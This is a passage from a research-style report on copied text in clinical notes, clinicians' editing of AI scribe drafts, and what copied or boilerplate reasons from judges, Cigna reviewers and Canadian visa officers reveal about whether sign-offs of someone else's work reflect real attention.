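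In four common types of note, the share of text that was duplicated rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Some of this rise probably comes from the method. The collection begins in January 2015, so a note from March 2015 could be matched against at most three months of earlier notes, while a note from 2020 could be matched against five years. The hospitals also replaced their inpatient record system during the period.

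In *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) compared each note only with the same author's previous note about the same patient, so the age of the collection mattered much less. At their medical center in Oregon, the median share of repeated text rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018. That is 1.2 percentage points a year, compared with more than 4 in Pennsylvania. Notes very likely did become more repetitive, but perhaps not as fast as the Pennsylvania figures suggest. The median Oregon note also grew from 401 words to 642.

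### Why the studies disagree

Some early research counted notes that contained any copied text, which gives very different numbers from counting copied words. Zhang and colleagues describe two such studies of the US veterans' health system. In one, researchers read 1,891 notes and found copied text in about 20% of them. In the other, a program searched 167,076 progress notes for shared runs of at least 40 words and found copied text in 9%. Counting notes this way gives a note with one pasted paragraph the same weight as a note pasted whole, and a 40-word minimum misses shorter copied passages.

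Wrenn and colleagues measured how much of the text in hospital notes was repeated. According to Cohen and colleagues' summary, the study aligned 1,670 notes line by line using edit distance. Sign-out notes, which doctors write when they hand patients over to the next shift, were the most repetitive.

A 2017 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* used provenance data and found that 46% of the text in progress notes was copied and 36% was imported through templates. Its conference abstract, *How Original? Characterizing the Source of Text in Progress Notes*, gives 50% and 33%, based on 23,630 notes by 460 medical students, residents and hospital physicians.

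| Study | Notes | What counted as reuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrenn and colleagues | Hospital, several types | Lines that align with the patient's other notes | 78% of sign-out notes, 54% of progress notes, 30% of admission notes |
| The 2017 provenance study | Hospital progress notes | Text logged as copied or imported | 46% copied, 36% imported, 18% typed |
| Payne and colleagues | Hospital progress notes, 2016–17 | Overlap with the previous day's note | Median 66% |
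| Rule and colleagues, text comparison | Outpatient progress notes, 2018 | Identical sequences in the author's last note on the patient | Median 58.8% |
| Rule and colleagues, provenance data | Outpatient progress notes, 2018 | Text logged as copied or templated | 14.7% copied, 55.9% templated, 29.4% typed |
| Steinkamp and colleagues | All types, 2015–20 | Ten-word runs found in any earlier text on the patient | 50.1% of words |

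The two Oregon rows describe the same medical center in the same year. More than half of a typical note repeated the previous one, yet clinicians had copied only about a seventh of the text. Templates explain most of the gap. If a template inserts the same headings and normal examination findings at every visit, a text comparison counts them as repetition even though nobody pasted them. The two measures can also differ in the other direction, because a template can import new text that nobody typed, such as that morning's blood results.

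The share of copied text also varies by setting, and was about three times as high in the 2017 hospital study as in the Oregon clinics. Hospital doctors write about the same patient every day, though little may have changed, while an outpatient may not return for months. Templates also differ between hospitals. Payne and colleagues attribute the similarity of the notes they studied mainly to copying, because the most heavily templated sections made up only 22% of the average note. The effect of experience isn't consistent either. Trainees' notes were more repetitive than senior doctors' notes in Payne and colleagues' hospitals, but in Oregon they were 7 percentage points less repetitive after adjustment for other factors.

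None of these figures is the copying rate for medicine as a whole. A figure can serve as a benchmark only if it comes from a study with the same method, type of note and setting, and for most offices no study will match on all three.

The 2017 abstract recommends identifying typed text on the grounds that this shows more accurately how much "active thought" a clinician puts into a note. The log can't establish how much thought went into a note, because one doctor may spend ten minutes deciding whether yesterday's plan is still right and then change one word, while another may type three new sentences without looking at the chart.

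### Duplication as a rational response

Steinkamp and colleagues argue that duplication on this scale comes from what they call the *note paradigm*, not from individual clinicians behaving badly. Electronic systems inherited this way of organising records from paper charts. It requires a new document for every encounter and a separate one from every author.

Suppose a patient with heart failure, kidney disease and a drug allergy spends ten days in hospital. Most of what the doctors wrote on the first day is still true on the tenth, and the doctor on duty that night may have time to read only the latest note. If each note contained only the day's changes, she would have to go back through nine earlier notes to learn about the allergy. The day doctor keeps everything in one place by copying yesterday's note and editing it. Clinicians wouldn't need to copy notes if they could all edit one shared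 document.

The researchers call the alternative problem *scatter*, and they measure it as the number of notes someone must open to find 500 words of new text. A telephone note contains 42 new words on average, so it takes about twelve of them. An inpatient history and physical, the long note that doctors write on admission, contains 798, so one is enough. Most types of note had either high duplication, like progress notes, or high scatter, like telephone notes, but not both. Operative notes avoid both problems, since a surgeon describes one event at length and rarely has to update the account.

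Because of this trade-off, Steinkamp and colleagues warn hospitals against simply banning copying. They would prefer documents that several clinicians can edit, with a version history that preserves the older text for legal purposes. Such systems exist, but few hospitals use them.

The figures support part of this argument. Duplication was common in every clinical profession and highest in the notes that staff must update most often, as the theory predicts. It was also split almost evenly between same-author and cross-author text, which is consistent with both rules contributing. But Steinkamp and colleagues measured text and didn't ask anyone why they copied it. Copying yesterday's note saves time whether or not the author rereads it, so a doctor who copies may be managing information sensibly or avoiding work.

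Payne and colleagues have some direct evidence on motives from focus groups. Some note writers described the progress note as a reminder to themselves, others as a message to colleagues or a billing document. Hospital leaders valued the notes as a collective memory that saved staff from working everything out again. The researchers write that doctors there treat the note as a "living, communal document" and don't regard copying as plagiarism.

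Copying saves clinicians time when they write but gives readers more to get through. In Pennsylvania, the median patient's record had 4,285 words. A doctor with ten such patients would have about 86 single-spaced pages to read, and roughly half of the text would be repetition. A mistake that spreads by copying may also become impossible to correct, because nobody can find every copy.

The argument only partly carries over to reviewers who approve AI recommendations. The benefits office also requires new text for every decision, and its form may offer no better way than copying to record "same reasons as last time". However, clinicians mostly copy text about the same patient, and facts such as an allergy still apply the next day. A reviewer who reuses a rationale usually applies it to a different applicant, and Cohen and colleagues found very little reuse between patients. An office shouldn't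 treat 50% as a normal level of overlap between different people's files, although it might be a fair guide for annual renewals of the same person's claim.

### When an AI drafts the note

A low rate of duplication no longer means that a person probably composed the text, because an AI scribe may have drafted it. An *AI scribe*, or ambient AI, records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts a note, which the clinician can edit before signing. The draft describes today's conversation, so few of its ten-word runs will match older notes. The Pennsylvania program would count most of it as new, even if the clinician wrote none of it.

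Use of AI scribes is growing quickly. In *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care*, the share of outpatient consultations that used one rose from 2.7% to about 31% in the 16 months to December 2025. Their effect on note length is mixed. In *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians*, the average progress note grew from 5,683 to 5,961 characters after clinicians adopted a scribe, although their time on notes fell from 6.2 to 5.3 minutes per appointment. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, scribe use was associated with notes that were 690 characters shorter.

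To measure a clinician's contribution, researchers have to compare the signed note with the AI's draft. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report on 31 physicians who volunteered to try an AI scribe in California in 2024. The vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed 9.0% of the words in the median note and left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, the median draft had 168 words. Doctors typically added 50 words, and they deleted nothing in at least half of the 248 notes.

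Clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, seem to have edited much more. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared 62,811 sections of notes with their drafts. Clinicians dropped 216,199 sentences, inserted 165,939 and reworded 52,542, or about three dropped and nearly three inserted per section. These counts are somewhat high, because the method treats a heavily reworded sentence as one deletion and one insertion. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, found 29% fewer medical terms in final notes than in drafts at the same institution. They classed most of the 207 clinicians as moderate editors, but four made no net change to the number of everyday health terms in any section. Even those four may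 have made important corrections, since changing a dose would not affect the count.

The content of clinicians' edits is more informative than the amount they change. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 713 edits in 200 notes. Of these edits, 40.0% concerned tests, procedures and other orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and 25.9% diagnoses. Some edits fell into more than one group. Only 7.2% concerned style. In one example, a clinician corrected "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg. The sample contained only notes that clinicians had edited, so it doesn't show how often they missed such errors.

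Interviews with 30 clinicians in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explain some of these edits. Participants described drafts that attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient or recorded a suspected diagnosis as confirmed. To correct either mistake, a clinician has to read the draft and know the case. But some edits had other purposes, such as billing. For legal protection, one clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling the disease out. This kind of caution may partly explain why clinicians in Zhou and colleagues' study added expressions of doubt more often than they removed them.

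A draft may also go unedited because it needs no changes. Taylor and colleagues asked the physicians to rate 356 drafts, and they found no problems in 68%. That is far more than the 14.9% that went unedited, so physicians evidently changed many drafts that were already acceptable. However, 5.3% of the rated drafts contained an error with a risk of serious harm. If unedited notes had such errors at the same rate, about eight of the 143 would have gone into patients' records with one. The real number may well be lower, because physicians presumably edited the bad drafts more often, but the pilot didn't link the ratings to the editing data. The most common problem was an omission, in 18% of drafts. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, notes that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the clinician has to notice that something is missing.

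Taylor and colleagues suggest that hospitals track the share of unedited notes over time to see whether physicians are becoming less vigilant. This share would be easy to measure, but it would also rise if the scribe made fewer mistakes, so it is ambiguous in the same way as a falling override rate.

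## Does copied text mean that the clinician was not paying attention?

Copied text is weak evidence of inattention, because attentive clinicians copy too. Its strength as evidence depends on how much more often inattentive clinicians copy. If every clinician on a ward copies text into every note, finding copied text in one note tells an auditor nothing about whether its author was paying attention. Some kinds of copying may be more informative, especially copying statements that are no longer true.

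### Copying in an intensive care unit

Grattan and colleagues combined data on where the text in progress notes came from with a check for errors in the copied text. They classified the text of 60,127 notes written between 2017 and 2022 in a medical intensive care unit in Oregon. The notes came from residents, who are doctors in specialist training and do most of the writing there, and from attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise them.

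| | Residents | Attending physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 10,690 characters | 1,922 characters |
| Copied text | 50% | 17% |
| Templated text | 34% | 57% |
| Direct text | 16% | 26% |

The copied share of residents' notes rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. Attending physicians copied no more in 2022 than in 2017. It seems much more likely that residents changed how they write notes than that their attention halved in five years while their supervisors' held steady.

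The researchers also tested whether residents copied more when they were busy. They scored each day by how many notes a resident wrote, relative to that resident's own quietest and busiest days. On busier days the templated share rose (a correlation of 0.23) and the direct share fell (−0.21), but the copied share hardly changed (0.07). Workload accounted for less than 1% of the variation in copying, so copying looks more like the normal way to write a note than a shortcut for busy days. Notes were also longer on busier days, with a reported correlation of 0.86, which is surprisingly high compared with the others.

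### What the 521 errors show

One reviewer then checked a random sample of 180 notes written by residents in 2022, fifteen from each month. The software highlighted the copied text and masked everything else. The reviewer compared the copied statements with lab results, radiology reports, consultants' recommendations, signed orders and the log of medicines given, all from the 24 hours before the author last revised the note. Seven notes were excluded because the patient had left the unit that day. All 173 remaining notes contained copied text, and 79 contained text from another author.

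The reviewer found 521 errors in 149 notes (86%), or about three per note.

| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 320 | The patient has an active order for an antibiotic, but the plan leaves it out |
| Commission | 143 | The note has a sedating drug on hold, but the patient is still receiving it |
| Temporal | 58 | The note has a heart drug being stopped after an improvement, but the patient has since worsened and restarted it |

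An error rate of 86% is high, but nobody checked the typed text, so there is nothing to compare it with. *Lost in transcription*, a study of surgical ward rounds, found that nearly a third of the major points staff discussed never reached the patient's notes. This suggests that omissions are a general weakness of clinical notes. The study is an imperfect baseline for typed text, though, because its researchers list copying among the possible causes of inaccurate notes, along with interruptions and lack of time.

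The masking also makes the omissions hard to interpret. If a resident copied yesterday's plan and typed "started ampicillin" underneath, the reviewer would have seen only the copied plan and might have counted the antibiotic as missing. The reviewer certainly missed other errors, because they could not check what a patient had complained of that morning.

If copying produced most of these errors, notes with more copied text should have had more of them. Only temporal errors followed this pattern, with a correlation of 0.22. They were also slightly more common the longer a patient had been in hospital (0.15). Omissions and commissions were not detectably related to the share of copied text. The 0.22 correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation, and part of it may be an effect of the method. The reviewer read only copied text, so a note with more of it offered more chances to find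 an outdated sentence.

On the other hand, the number of outdated statements was probably higher than 58. One of the study's examples of a commission error is "No new imaging", which a resident had carried forward from a two-day-old note although the patient had had two X-rays in the previous 24 hours. The statement was wrong because it was outdated, so it could just as well have counted as a temporal error.

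### Stale and harmless copying

Software that measures overlap gives the same score to stale and harmless copying. *Stale copying* repeats a statement that was true when someone first wrote it but no longer is, while *harmless copying* repeats a fact that still holds, such as an allergy or a childhood operation.

Some phrases become outdated almost immediately. A physician quoted by MDedge, a medical news outlet, gives the example of blood in the urine "6 days ago", which is wrong as soon as someone copies it into a later day's note. *Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR*, a systematic review by Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues (2017), describes a doctor who permanently lost the trust of a comatose patient's family after telling them that the patient had recently had surgery. Staff had been copying "postoperative day 2" into the daily notes for five and a half weeks.

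Other statements become outdated slowly. In an article by Kearney-Strouse, a physician describes a family history that doctors have copied for seven years without updating, even though a young relative of the patient recently died of a sudden cardiac problem. A program could flag "postoperative day 2" on day 40 without any other information about the patient, but it could not flag this family history because the death isn't in the record.

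Copying can also spread a statement that was never true. Dean (2018), in *EHR Copy and Paste and Patient Safety*, retells the case of a patient whose record used "PE" to mean "physical examination". Later clinicians read it as "pulmonary embolism", a clot in the lung, and copied that diagnosis from note to note until the patient had an unnecessary CT scan. A doctor who read the whole note carefully could still have believed the diagnosis.

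It also matters which section of the note contains the copied text. In the Oregon unit, the physical examination contained copied text in 131 of the 173 notes, and in 18 notes it consisted entirely of another author's text. Copied findings, unlike a copied allergy, raise doubt about whether the resident examined the patient. They don't prove that the resident skipped the examination, since a patient on a ventilator may well have the same findings two days in a row. But an auditor would have more reason to ask about copied findings than about any other copying in the study.

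### Clinicians' own account

For *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* (2025), Corby, Ash and colleagues interviewed 22 clinicians in 2023 at the Oregon university where Grattan and colleagues work. The clinicians called copying "a survival mechanism" and a "necessary evil". They said they had too many patients and too little time, and that billing and legal rules required them to include a lot in each note. Several said that copying kept colleagues informed and the notes consistent. Another reason was accuracy, because copying a radiologist's report preserves its exact wording, while retyping or dictating it may introduce a mistake.

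All 22 participants also said that copying can put errors into notes, and some admitted that they had forgotten to update copied text, especially in hectic settings. Others worried that copying weakens critical thinking, since a trainee who carries everything forward never has to decide what matters. Some were distressed at using a tool they distrusted.

One faculty member said, "when I'm busier, I tend to copy/paste more and copy forward more". The log data from the intensive care unit only weakly support this. The two studies covered rather different people, though. Residents write most of the unit's notes, but only two of the 22 interviewees were residents or fellows. The interviewees had also volunteered while the institution was discussing whether to restrict or ban copying, so they may have been keen to defend it.

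Two older findings collected by Tsou and colleagues show how differently clinicians can treat copied text. In the study that found copied text in about 20% of 1,891 notes, clinicians had substantially edited nearly 90% of the copied material and had carried only six notes forward unchanged. But in a survey of 143 dermatology residents, 83% said they had copied an earlier author's account of a patient's medical, social or family history without confirming that it was accurate. An auditor who saw only the finished text could not have told which copied histories someone had confirmed.

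### Is a contradiction better evidence than overlap?

A program could check each note for statements that conflict with the rest of the patient's record. A conflict should be more informative about the author's attention than copied text, because an attentive author has a reason to correct a false sentence but no reason to reword a true one. All 173 notes in the Oregon sample contained copied text, so its presence could not have distinguished one resident from another, but at most 58 contained a temporal error.

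An example with invented figures shows how much a contradiction could help to identify inattention. Suppose that the author did not check the patient's current state in 200 of 1,000 notes, and that 30% of those notes contradict the record, compared with 10% of the other 800. Then 60 of the unchecked notes and 80 of the others contain a contradiction, so finding one raises the probability that the author did not check from 20% to 43%. If every note contains some copied text, finding it leaves that probability at 20%. Nobody has measured the real percentages, because none of these studies observed attention directly.

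Even in this favourable example, most of the contradictions come from careful authors. *From Sentiment to Signal* proposes software to compare the risk implied by a clinician's notes with the risk implied by the patient's measurements, and it explains how a careful author's note can conflict with the measurements. When the measurements look worse than the note, the team may have missed a deterioration, or they may have seen it and not yet written it down. The note may also be late or copied, a sensor may be faulty, or the software may have misread something. The paper presents no new data. It recommends that, until clinicians have reviewed enough cases to know how often each explanation applies, such a conflict be treated as a prompt to look at the patient again. It also suggests giving more weight to conflicts that persist after the next note, which would exclude many caused only by timing.

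The reviewer in the Oregon study detected most of the errors by comparing the note with orders, drug records and other evidence of what the hospital had done. When the note described a heart drug as being stopped but the drug record showed that it was running again, someone had noticed that the patient was worse and restarted it. That person may have been the resident who left the old sentence in place. The contradiction shows that the author didn't reread the note closely, but it is much weaker evidence that the author wasn't watching the patient.

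A contradiction test will also miss much inattentive copying. If a patient's condition doesn't change, a doctor can copy yesterday's plan without reading it and the plan will still be correct, just as a reviewer who accepts the AI's decision without opening the file will be right whenever the AI is. Agreement with the record is weak evidence of attention too, because software automatically fills many notes with current lab values, which match the record whether or not anyone has looked at them. *From Sentiment to Signal* therefore recommends removing these values before comparing the note with the record.

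### Diagnostic errors and other harm

Inattention matters in medicine mainly because it can harm patients, so a link between copying and harm would be indirect evidence of inattention. Tsou and colleagues searched the literature up to January 2015 and found only two studies that related copying to clinical outcomes, along with some case reports.

One of the two, *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings* (Singh, Giardina and colleagues, 2013), identified 190 diagnostic errors at two US health systems, mostly by looking for patients who returned or were hospitalized unexpectedly within 14 days of a visit. In 14 of these cases (7.4%), the practitioner had pasted earlier progress notes into the note for the visit. Copying mistakes contributed to the error in five of those 14 (35.7%), or 2.6% of all the errors. Dean's article attributes more than 35% of the errors to copying,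 apparently by applying the percentage for the 14 cases to all 190.

Singh and colleagues did not report how often practitioners copied when the diagnosis was right. Another study in Tsou and colleagues' review found copied material in 10.8% of 239 outpatient notes. The settings and definitions differ, but the comparison does not suggest that copying was unusually common where doctors missed a diagnosis. Missing reasoning was far more common than copying. In 81.1% of the error cases, the note did not list the conditions that might explain the patient's symptoms, though this figure has no comparison group either.

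The other study, by Turchin and colleagues, concerned advice on diet, exercise and weight for people with diabetes. When doctors recorded this advice in fresh wording, patients reached their blood sugar target sooner. When doctors copied the wording from an earlier note, patients did no better than those with no recorded advice. This is the best evidence that copied text sometimes describes something that didn't happen, or happened only in passing. But a patient's lack of progress could also cause the copying, because a doctor has little reason to write a new sentence about weight and blood sugar that never change.

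Tsou and colleagues describe a chemotherapy patient whose admission note called for heparin to prevent blood clots, but nobody ordered it. After the patient moved to another service, staff copied the statement for five days, presumably believing that the patient was getting the drug. The patient developed a clot in the lung shortly after going home. The drug record contradicted the note every day and, unlike in the intensive care example, nobody had acted. A program that compared the two would have caught this failure of attention. Case reports can't show how often this happens, because nobody publishes the cases in which copied text was correct.

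### What happened when a hospital restricted copying

If copying makes doctors less attentive, restricting it should improve care. *Restricted use of copy and paste in electronic health records* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) examines a hospital in Taiwan that tried this in July 2016. Its computer system blocked users from saving any progress note more than 70% similar to earlier documents.

The prevalence of copying fell from 35.7% to 23.7%. Readmissions for the same disease within 14 days fell from 3.5% to 1.5%, but deaths and length of stay did not change. Doctors finished 91.8% of discharge summaries within three days, down from 93.7%.

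The timing makes it doubtful that the rule caused the whole improvement. Most of the drop in copying came in the first 11 months, when readmissions fell only to 2.7%. Readmissions then dropped abruptly to 0.9%, about a year after the rule began. The hospital introduced electronic medication notes for inpatients in 2017, and the study had no comparison hospital that might have shown the effect of such changes. The rule tested only similarity, so a doctor could satisfy it by rewording yesterday's note without going back to the patient.

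### Cloned notes and attestations

US payers instead ask whether the doctor provided the billed service, and they call a note *cloned* when its text looks like a copy of another note. In a letter to hospital leaders, the federal government condemned "cloning of medical records in order to inflate what providers get paid".

Zhang, Shubina and colleagues tested the suspicion that doctors clone notes for money in *Following the money* (2013), using 155,168 primary care visits by patients with diabetes. Under the billing rules, a doctor could charge more for a visit by recording its length and stating that more than half of it was spent on counselling. Such a sentence is an *attestation*, a standard statement that the author did something. When copied counselling text appeared with a statement of time, the odds of a higher charge were 70.5% lower than for counselling in fresh wording. If doctors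 were cloning notes for money, the charges should have been higher.

The researchers think doctors most likely copied both the advice and the statement of time from an earlier note, then billed for what they had actually done that day. If so, the doctors billed accurately but signed false statements about their time, apparently without meaning to deceive anyone. This is a warning for anyone who relies on attestations. The study looked only at lifestyle advice at practices linked to two academic hospitals, and it could have missed a few doctors who did inflate their charges.

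Tsou and colleagues cite a federal report in which only 24% of organisations had a policy on copying. As its title states, a policy listed by the American Medical Association (2025) opposes using the Medicare agency's electronic records initiative to look for suspected fraud by doctors. A more cooperative approach may work better. An auditor told MDedge that her group practice has very few problems with copying because she works closely with its doctors.

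In court, repetition can count against a doctor whatever the reason for it. The physician in Kearney-Strouse's article warns that repeatedly pasting the same note can make its author look clinically inattentive in a malpractice claim. Tsou and colleagues describe a primary care physician who copied the same assessment and plan through 12 visits over two years and failed to diagnose a patient's heart disease. The patient died of a heart attack, and the physician was liable. An emergency department had told the patient to see this physician for a stress test, so the repeated plan was evidence that the test had been left undone.

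### From notes to rationales

The main defence of copying in medicine is that a note stores information for the next reader. That defence doesn't apply to a reviewer's rationale, which exists only to justify one decision. The earlier rationale is still in the earlier applicant's file, and nobody needs it repeated in the next one. A reviewer could still defend reusing her wording as a way to save time or to keep similar cases consistent.

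Omissions were the most common error in the Oregon notes, but this kind of error hardly applies to reviewers' rationales, because a sound rationale may mention only the fact that decided the case. A progress note should cover all of a patient's treatment.

Stale copying has an equivalent in reviewers' reasons, where text is wrong because it was copied from another person's case. Suppose a reviewer in the benefits office writes that an applicant's tenancy ended in March, but the applicant owns her home. The sentence was probably true of somebody else. This is stronger evidence of a perfunctory review than an outdated line in a hospital note. The resident who left in the old sentence about the heart drug may still have been treating the patient correctly, and the drug record would show it. The benefits reviewer's whole task was to examine the file, and there is usually no separate record to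 show that she did so carefully. The reviewer may still have read the file and then pasted the wrong paragraph, so the office should ask her before drawing a conclusion.

Most short rationales will never fail such a test, because they contain nothing that could be true of one applicant and false of another. "Consistent with policy" contradicts a file only if the decision was wrong. If an office disciplined reviewers only for contradictions, they would learn to leave out the facts. Requiring a sentence such as "I have read the full file" would not help much either, since reviewers can paste that too, as the doctors apparently did with their statements of time.

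## What have written reasons revealed about other people who sign off on someone else's work?

Judges, insurance doctors, visa officers and programmers often sign off on something that another person or a program has prepared. They accept or reject a draft, a recommendation or a ready-made reason, so their position is closer to an AI reviewer's than that of a clinician who updates a record by copying yesterday's note. In all four groups, critics have treated identical, empty or missing reasons as a sign that nobody examined the case. This was usually enough to raise suspicion, but firm findings nearly always had other evidence behind them, such as the time the signer took or a fact in the file that contradicted the reason.

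### Judges and the prosecution's draft

A prisoner sentenced to death in Texas can challenge the conviction in a further proceeding, where a state trial judge has to settle the disputed facts. The prosecutors may give the judge a draft of the findings, ready to sign. In 2018, Jordan Steiker, James Marcus and Thea Posel published a study in the *Houston Law Review* of how judges used these drafts in Harris County, the US county responsible for the most executions. According to the Death Penalty Information Center, they found that judges adopted the prosecutors' findings in 96% of the cases where the facts were contested.

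That figure has the same weakness as a high approval rate, since the prosecutors may have been right most of the time. But each draft came from one side of a dispute, so even a judge who agreed with the prosecutors' conclusion would probably want to change something in their account of the facts.

Copied mistakes are better evidence. The Center reports that in many cases courts adopted proposed orders without correcting typing errors or changing the headings. A typing error in a draft works like an accidental seeded error, because a judge who read the draft closely would probably have corrected it. A wrong heading is even harder to overlook. Neither mistake proves that the judge ignored the evidence, because a judge could study the whole record, decide that the prosecutors were right, and then sign their draft without reading it closely.

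Timing helps to show whether a judge checked the findings before signing them. In the Freeney case, a judge adopted the prosecutors' findings verbatim the next day. That left little time to check a capital case against the record, although a judge who already knew the case well might have needed less. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, still deferred to the findings. Once a judge signs prosecutors' findings, they become the court's own, and other courts must defer to them in later appeals. Something similar could happen in the benefits office if an appeals officer gave weight to a reviewer's findings without knowing that the reviewer had pasted them from the AI.

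### Insurance doctors who signed in batches

In many US states, a company doctor must review a claim before a health insurer can reject it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled some of these reviews. Its PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system compared claims with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for each illness. When a claim didn't match, the software marked it for denial and a doctor signed. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without seeing patients' records. One said it took ten seconds to sign fifty.

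Cigna sent Nick van Terheyden a letter refusing to pay for his $350 blood test because it was not "medically necessary". Van Terheyden, a doctor, found the wording so vague that he suspected the signer had taken little care over his case. The letter wasn't enough to confirm his suspicion, because a doctor who had read his file and disagreed with him might have sent the same letter.

Cigna's internal records were far more damaging. The doctor who signed the letter had denied about 60,000 claims in one month. Over two months in 2022, the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctor who signed the letter made 121,000 of the denials in January and February. She didn't read all of those files, since even one minute on each would have taken her about 2,000 hours, roughly six times what a full-time employee works in two months.

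Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said these reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. It didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers. But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviews PxDx denials and that manual review would be an "administrative hassle". He defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

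Muney's defence is a reminder that the list may have been right about most claims, even though the doctors signed too quickly to have examined the files. There is little evidence on this, partly because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. In a letter to the company, Representative Rodgers noted that about 80% of a different group of Cigna denials, refusals to authorise procedures in advance, were overturned. According to ProPublica, Rodgers suggested only that PxDx denials might be similar. If 5% of 300,000 patients appealed and 80% of them won, Cigna would reverse 12,000 denials, and nobody would look again at the 285,000 that weren't appealed.

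Van Terheyden appealed, and the reply was more specific than the first letter but no better. Another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no previous vitamin D deficiency, which is what the test was meant to detect. A program that searches for stock phrases would probably not have flagged this letter, because it referred to the patient's own records. An outside doctor then reviewed those records and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

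The reporting led to a class action in California, in which two Cigna members accuse the company of failing to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. According to The Hospitalist, the court records give the same average of 1.2 seconds. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable" and said it uses the technology to verify the coding of standard, low-cost procedures. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a doctor who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law.

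PxDx is the closest of these cases to AI oversight because software made the recommendation and a professional signed it, although the software was a matching list, not a learning system. Cigna could find out what its doctors were doing without studying the wording of its letters, because it already sent each doctor a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

### Visa officers and ready-made reasons

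Canadian visa officers use Chinook, an Excel-based tool developed in 2018 to help with growing numbers of applications. It sets out each applicant's details in columns and offers pre-generated reasons for refusal, which the officer can adapt. In *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, two immigration lawyers, Karas and Asadi (2026), describe the immigration department's position that Chinook doesn't use AI to make decisions and doesn't recommend them. The officer therefore makes the decision and the software supplies the wording, which is the reverse of what happens in the benefits office.

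Refused applicants can ask the Federal Court to review whether a decision was reasonable. In *Safarian* (Federal Court, 2023), the officer's notes consisted largely of sentences that the judge had seen many times and that appeared to come from Chinook. The judge held that such boilerplate is not objectionable in itself, because visa officers have a very large number of applications to decide and their reasons don't need to be long. But the court must be satisfied that the officer thought about the facts of the case, and the same sentence may be reasonable in one case and unreasonable in another.

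Two later rulings show how this works: *Shaikh* (Federal Court, 2024) and *Shaterhosseini* (Federal Court, 2026). In both cases, an officer refused a visa partly because the applicant "does not have significant family ties outside Canada", or very nearly those words. Neither ruling mentions Chinook.

| | *Shaikh* | *Shaterhosseini* |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the trip | A 16-month master's degree | A visit to his partner and children |
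| Close relatives abroad | Parents and two siblings in Pakistan | Parents and four siblings in Iran |
| Close relatives in Canada | None mentioned | Common-law spouse and their children |
| What the judge decided | The sentence was unintelligible, and the refusal could not stand | The refusal was reasonable |

The sentence looks false in both cases if read literally. Software that compared it with the application forms would have flagged both refusals, and Shaterhosseini had more relatives abroad than Shaikh. The judge upheld the refusal in Shaterhosseini's case because the officer had also noted his family ties in Canada, and a man whose partner and children live in Vancouver may well be less inclined to leave. Nothing in Shaikh's file explained the sentence. A contradiction therefore mattered only when it left the decision without support, and recognizing when it did takes some understanding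 of the case.

The judges drew the strongest conclusions about officers' attention when stock reasons failed to address an applicant's main point. In *Khosravi* (Federal Court, 2023), the applicant had left engineering for tourism and wanted a diploma in hotel management so that she could open a resort on family land. The officer gave three stock sentences, one of which said the course was redundant given her earlier studies and work. She had studied in another field, however, and had worked as a tour guide rather than in hotels. The judge wrote that one sentence of explanation might have been enough, and that its absence "leads me to believe that the officer simply did not consider the facts". He suspected that the officer had picked out a few facts and ticked the matching boxes, but he did not know whether Chinook was the cause.

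The refusal in *Safarian* failed for a different reason. The officer used boilerplate but also discounted a letter in which the applicant's employer promised him a promotion after his business degree, because it didn't mention a higher salary. Somebody had evidently read the letter. The judge called the officer's reasons "devoid of logic" and set the refusal aside, partly because this was an unreasonable ground for discounting the letter. A researcher who collected overturned refusals as examples of perfunctory review would wrongly include this one.

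#### The arguments that failed

Applicants have had much less success challenging the process than challenging the reasons. Karas and Asadi describe two early cases, *Haghshenas* and *Raja*, in which applicants objected to the use of Chinook and lost because they couldn't show that it had affected the decisions in their own cases.

In *Mehrara* (Federal Court, 2024), the applicants calculated how much time the officer had for their file. The judge gave this no weight because the calculation rested on untested assumptions, which the government disputed. Time was persuasive evidence against Cigna because the company had recorded it. The applicants also noted that the officer's sworn statement resembled one that another officer had given in a similar case. The judge answered that a lawyer who helped draft it might have chosen the wording, so the officer could still have been describing her own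 experience. The match may have come from a common source, as it can when clinicians share a template.

They won anyway, because the officer's reasons didn't fit the evidence. The officer had doubted that a management course was a logical step for the main applicant, but she had explained in detail that her workshop had closed during the pandemic and that she wanted the skills to run a new one.

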